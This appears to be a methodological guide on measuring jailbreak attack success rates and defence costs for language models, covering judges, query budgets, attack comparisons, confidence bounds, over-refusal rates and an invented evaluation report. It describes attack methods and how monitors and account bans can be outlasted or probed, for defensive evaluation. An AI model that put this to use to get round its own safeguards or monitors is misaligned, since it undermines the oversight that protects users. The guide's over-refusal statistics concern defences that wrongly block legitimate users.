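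The guard replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, which the researchers used to tell the guard's refusals from the model's. A reply that exactly matches the message is a guard block, and a separate judge can identify the model's own refusals among the rest. The match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would also catch refusals that the model wrote. If several layers return the same message, the evaluator needs a private log that shows which layer sent it.

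A guard's refusal rate can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused many of the same requests without it. Suppose a model would refuse 90 of 100 requests by itself, and a guard in front of it blocks 98. The guard can have prevented at most 10 harmful replies. Running the same attacks without the guard shows how much it adds.

### A procedure for scoring attempts

An evaluator with access to the system's logs can score each attempt as follows:

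1. **Record every layer.** Save each guard's input and decision, the model's original reply, and the reply that the user received.
2. **Use an independent judge.** Choose one that played no part in the attack, preferably from another developer, and hide the attack's own scores from it. Unlike the guard, this judge should see the plain request, so that it can tell whether the reply answers it.
3. **Have people check a sample.** Hide the judge's verdicts from them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four useful labels: refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent.
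4. **Test for real help.** Ask experts to review the replies that look harmful, or run the same attack on harmless questions with known answers.
5. **Count each event separately.** For example, of 1,000 attempts, 400 might pass the guard, 250 avoid a refusal, 90 look harmful and 30 give real help.

The human sample should cover every subject in the test, because judges are weak on different subjects. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the ShieldGemma classifier flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than other judges did, but it flagged more replies about chemical and radiological weapons.

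The sample should also include replies that the judge did not flag. In the audit for *Escaping Alignment*, people found harm in 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed. The run produced about 4 million replies, and the judges passed most of them. If the sample was representative, the judges missed roughly 120,000 harmful replies, several times as many as they caught. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three examples, so an evaluator who needs to know how much harm the judge misses should check several hundred unflagged replies.

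## Counting successes and reporting the result

Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, and every attempt is independent. A tester who makes one attempt at each of 100 requests will probably see no successes and report an ASR of 0%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a single request will succeed 63% of the time, because

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

Both results describe the same attack on the same system. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by plotting ASR against the number of calls. The curve for this attack would pass through 1% at 10 calls, 10% at 100, 63% at 1,000 and 99% at 5,000.

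The curve also helps to show whether a defence only slows the attack or protects some requests completely. In the first case the curve reaches the same height later, and in the second it levels off lower down. If the curve is still rising at the last budget tested, the evaluator can't tell which is happening and should report that successes were still increasing when the test ended.

### When the simple formula fails

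The formula assumes that every request is equally hard to jailbreak. Take 100 requests with an average success rate of 0.1% per attempt. If each has that chance, 1,000 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one request has a 10% chance and the other 99 have none, the average is still 0.1%, but the same number of attempts will break only one. The average rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate the ASR for a large budget.

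Estimating a separate rate for each request creates a different error. If each attempt at a request has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The tester would then estimate the request's rate as zero, even though at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on 159 HarmBench requests. Predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 12 percentage points, and nearly all were too low.

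Their own method missed by only 1.7 points. It assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After *n* attempts at each request, the predicted ASR at a larger budget *N* is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each request. A larger α means that the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster as attempts increase. If 40% of requests have been broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share. The predicted ASR is therefore 70% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000.

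The method did well on two models with three attacks, but the main test extrapolated only to ten times the measured budget. A beta distribution also gives every request some chance of being jailbroken, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the budget grows. That could badly overstate the danger if a defence makes some requests impossible to jailbreak. The forecast is useful for deciding how long to run a test, but the report should separate predicted points from measured ones.

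Attempts can also depend on one another. A feedback-driven attack may improve as it goes, making later attempts more likely to succeed, while a stateful monitor that blocks clusters of similar prompts can make them less likely to succeed. In either case, the evaluator has to run the search to the full budget they want to report on.

### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Published comparisons often give each attack a different budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair, because the two rates measure different things. They argue that attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if they measure the same quantity under a suitable threat model and the judge measures success validly in both tests.

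*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 attacks under the same limit of 100 calls to the target. The table gives the paper's average results for four of these attacks on five models, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The ReNeLLM attack rewrites a request and sets it inside another task.

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
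| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP beats Best-of-N at small budgets, matches it at 30 calls and trails it at 100 calls. PAIR beats Best-of-N at five calls but is far behind it at 100. A tester choosing the stronger of TAP and Best-of-N would therefore need to know how many calls a real attacker could make.

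The rates are probably too high, because the judge was a general safety classifier. The models were also fairly old. But the ranking changes are harder to dismiss, since all the attacks were tested with the same judge and targets.

He and colleagues count every reply that the target generates, including refusals, blocked replies and any used to warm up the attack. A batch of ten replies counts as ten calls. They record calls to the attacker model separately, and the two totals can differ a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached 60% success with one target call per request but needed about 17 attacker-model calls. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and about seven attacker-model calls. A provider can limit or monitor only the calls to its own system, so target calls matter most for testing a defence, but an estimate of the attack's cost should include both.

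He and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's gpt-oss models may have resisted AutoDAN-Turbo because they refuse in very uniform language, which gives the attack little to learn from. On HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but only 38.5% to gpt-oss-20b. TAP's success rate fell from 91.5% to 58%, while that of Best-of-N, which ignores the wording of refusals, fell only from 96% to 92%. Uniform refusals could produce this pattern, but the models differ in many other ways, and even Best-of-N's rate fell to 71% on the larger gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is a reason to run the missing experiment on refusal wording, but it doesn't show that uniform wording caused the resistance.

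### The same attack under different instructions

A curve measured with default settings may not describe the product customers use. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to act as a tutor or translator. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested whether such instructions change the results. The researchers prepared jailbreaks for seven open models under default conditions, then sent the same prompts again after giving each model one of five personality descriptions.

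In the most extreme case, the success rate of a probability-guided search on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. But another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

At least one of the five personality descriptions raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This count is weak evidence that the descriptions had an effect, because if they and the default differed only by chance, at least one of the five would still beat the default about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations, ignoring ties. The largest differences are much stronger evidence, since chance does not explain a rise from 1 success in 50 to 29 in 50.

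Ordinary job descriptions had large effects too. The researchers tested Llama 2 13B, which had a default ASR of 14%, with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. A philosophy tutor prompt raised the ASR by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. No personality was reliably safe or dangerous across models and attacks, so an evaluator can't predict which instructions will make attacks more likely to succeed.

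The researchers propose summarising this instability in a single score:

$$\mathrm{SSI}=1-2\times\mathrm{SD}$$

SD is the standard deviation of the ASR across conditions, with ASR expressed from 0 to 1. A high score means that the ASR is stable, whether or not the model is safe. Vicuna 7B scored 0.977 because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every condition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.621, but its default ASR of 90% was the highest of its six conditions, so every personality made it safer. The lowest and highest ASR would be more informative than the score.

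The models are old and the attacks were not re-optimised for each condition, so these numbers don't predict how a current product would perform. They are still a good reason to test with the product's real system prompt. If customers can write their own system prompts, the test should cover several typical ones.

### How much a clean result proves

A defence that allows no jailbreaks in a test may still allow some in use. Suppose the true success rate at a given budget is *p*, and the tester tries *n* independent requests. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence:

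$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Requests tested, with no successes | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When none of *n* requests succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's true success rate is about 3/*n*, except in very small tests. The clustering monitor that reduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking to zero successes in 35 requests could therefore have a true failure rate as high as about 8% against the same attack.

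The sample size in the formula is the number of requests tested, however many attempts are made on each. If the attack had failed 1,000 times on each of the 35 requests, counting all 35,000 attempts would seem to give a limit of less than 0.01%, but those attempts provide information only about the same 35 requests. Suppose the attack could break 5% of all the requests that an attacker might make. A random sample of 35 would contain none of those vulnerable requests about 17% of the time, and further attempts on that sample would not reveal the problem. Counting several paraphrases of one request separately causes a similar error, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

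Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, one with no harmful replies, should change someone's mind. If a system's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes that no affordable set of fixed prompts can provide enough evidence about the rarest and most serious harms.

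A good attack can provide more evidence from fewer tests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable rather than unsafe by nine. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would provide no evidence about which system was being tested. Evaluators rarely know these rates, but they can estimate them roughly by running the attack against deliberately weakened versions of the defence.

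When a test finds successes, the report should give an interval around each ASR. He et al. calculate theirs by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the whole curve. They do this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results at each budget forms the interval. The interval accounts for chance in which requests were tested, but not for variation between runs of the same attack or mistakes by the judge. If resources allow, the tester should repeat the whole attack at least once.

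### What the defence costs legitimate users

Every ASR needs an FPR measured on the same version of the system. For example, in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of encoded harmful prompts. It might have recognised the harm, or it might have refused anything encoded, and only testing it on encoded harmless prompts could show which.

Developers often check for lost usefulness with standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Hardly any of those questions involve topics covered by safety rules, so a defence can refuse many legitimate sensitive questions without affecting the score. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several defences on both kinds of question. Two of them refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benchmark questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate from the undefended model's 12% to 20%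 and 28%.

A guard's own log can also miss wrongful refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever part of the system is responsible. One of its safeguards was an instruction that made the model more likely to refuse. The instruction blocked nothing itself, so a count of blocks would have put its FPR at zero. But with the instruction, the model refused 39% of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8% without any safeguard. On a sample from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that look risky, it refused 86%.

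The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Yin and colleagues do not count a cautious answer as a false positive if it still gives useful information. This rule is sensible for a false positive rate, but it leaves out answers that the defence made worse without withholding them.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a public game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. The paper found that adding defensive instructions to the model's system prompt made its answers to ordinary requests shorter and changed their content, even when the model did not refuse. Shorter answers are not always worse, so people or a separate judge should also compare a sample of answers with and without the defence.

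### Counting whole sessions

Pfister and colleagues also argue for measuring both security and usefulness over whole sessions. An attacker needs only one success, however many attempts fail. A legitimate user may give up after one wrongful block, however many other questions the system answers. Their two measures are:

- **Attacker failure rate:** the share of attack sessions that end without a successful attack.
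- **Session completion rate:** the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

A developer can combine the two into one score,

$$V=(1-\lambda)\times\text{attacker failure}+\lambda\times\text{session completion}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to legitimate users. Suppose a strict defence stops 90% of attackers and lets 80% of legitimate sessions finish, while a milder one stops 70% and lets 98% finish. With λ at 0.2, the strict defence wins by 0.88 to 0.76. With λ at 0.8, the milder one wins by 0.92 to 0.82. The choice of λ is a judgement about what matters, so a report should give both original rates even if it also gives the score.

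The session completion rate depends heavily on whose sessions the tester uses. Pfister and colleagues compared 1,000 general chatbot prompts with 60 harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks, and most defences blocked a far larger share of the second set. Neither set represents any particular product, so a provider can improve on both by sampling its own traffic, with suitable privacy protections, and adding sessions from the fields the defence is most likely to affect.

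Measuring sessions also makes it possible to test a rule that ends a session after several blocks. Pfister and colleagues simulated such a rule on attacks that had got past all of their ordinary defences. Ending the session at the third block stopped 75% of these attacks, but it also ended more legitimate sessions. The researchers had assembled the legitimate sessions artificially from unrelated prompts and made them as long as the attackers' sessions. The attackers also had no chance to react to the rule, and could presumably have started new sessions. The result is a good reason to test such rules, but a provider should choose the threshold using its own traffic.

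### A report for an invented defence

This example is invented. A provider has added a defence called Breakwater to its chat assistant. Breakwater replaces explanatory refusals with a fixed refusal and adds a stateful monitor that works across accounts. The evaluator attacks the assistant with a version of TAP adapted to the monitor, using 200 harmful requests and allowing up to 1,000 calls for each.

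| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Complete product with its usual system prompt, November 2026 |
| Signals shown | Reply text, fixed refusal and response time; no token probabilities or reasoning |
| Attacker knowledge | Full description of the monitor's design, but not its thresholds |
| Queries | About 175,000 calls to the target with Breakwater on |
| Accounts | 20 accounts exempt from bans; normal rules would have banned about 10,500 |
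| Money and time | $700 for target calls and $1,900 for the attacker model; nine days to run, after three weeks of development by two people |
| Judge | A model that took no part in the attack; people checked every reported success and 300 other replies |
| FPR, ordinary queries | 0.5% of 10,000 (interval 0.4% to 0.7%), up from 0.2% |
| FPR, legitimate sensitive questions | 9% of 1,000 (interval 7.4% to 10.9%), up from 4% |
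| Legitimate sessions completed | 97%, down from 99% |
| Flags before first success | Median of 96, among the requests that the attack broke |
| Other operating conditions | ASR at 100 calls between 4% and 13% with five customers' system prompts |

The attack success rate (ASR) curve needs its own table. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method that works well for small samples and rates near zero.

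| Calls per request | ASR without Breakwater | ASR with Breakwater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% (3.5% to 10.2%) | 0% (0% to 1.9%) |
| 10 | 29% (23.2% to 35.6%) | 2% (0.8% to 5.0%) |
| 100 | 62% (55.1% to 68.4%) | 7% (4.2% to 11.4%) |
| 1,000 | 84% (78.3% to 88.4%) | 18% (13.3% to 23.9%) |

A fair summary would be: "Within 1,000 calls per request, an attacker who knew the design broke 18% of the requests, compared with 84% without Breakwater. The defence also raised wrongful refusals of sensitive questions from 4% to 9%." This is fairer than saying that Breakwater stops 98% of attacks, as a press release might, because that figure is the result at 10 calls. The ASR more than doubled between 100 and 1,000 calls, so the evaluator has no basis for saying at what level it would stop rising.

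If the provider bans an account after every 10 flags, an attacker who raises the median 96 flags before breaking a request would lose nine accounts. Replacing them at $1 each would hardly deter the attacker, but the provider would also have many chances to notice the search and respond. The median leaves out the 164 requests that the attack never broke, so the report should give the flags for those separately. Otherwise a defence that stopped all but the quickest attacks could appear to give less warning than a weaker one.

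This test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fixed refusal and how much from the monitor. To separate the two effects, the evaluator would need to run the same attack with each part switched on alone. If the evaluator also runs Best-of-N, its curve should appear beside TAP's even if the defence does worse against Best-of-N.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A full report could help an attacker as well as a customer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is the best worked example of how to divide the material for disclosure. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. The benchmark sends 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, both in plain form and rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The rewriting raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. These attacks don't adapt to the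 target's replies, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that do, but the disclosure rules apply equally to both.

| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its change under attack | Each model's results for particular harms or types of attack |
| Results for each harm and type of attack, averaged across models | The exact attacks, prompts and code |
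| The scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates | The judge's component models, instructions and thresholds |

Withholding the prompts makes misuse harder and also protects the benchmark, because developers can't train a model to recognise prompts they have never seen. Keeping the judge's details private similarly prevents developers from tuning a model to score well with that judge. Outsiders can't repeat the test, however, so MLCommons keeps the complete records and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions.

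Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and judge each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the information has lawful uses, and whether lack of information is what holds attackers back. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons plans to publish those results later.

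It has not done so yet because it will release such sensitive results only with margins of error, and its judge is not accurate enough to support them. In a check against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies and most unsafe ones would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies, about twice the highest overall figure in the results. The human-labelled replies must have been harder to judge or different in some other way, so nobody can use these rates to correct the published scores.

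For a single defence, the evaluator could publish everything in the Breakwater tables except details that would help someone repeat the attack. The provider should get the successful prompts and full logs privately, and early enough to act on them. If the test uncovers an unintended signal, such as a delay that reveals which guard acted, the evaluator can disclose publicly that there was a timing leak and how much it changed the ASR, but withhold how to measure the leak until the provider has fixed it.
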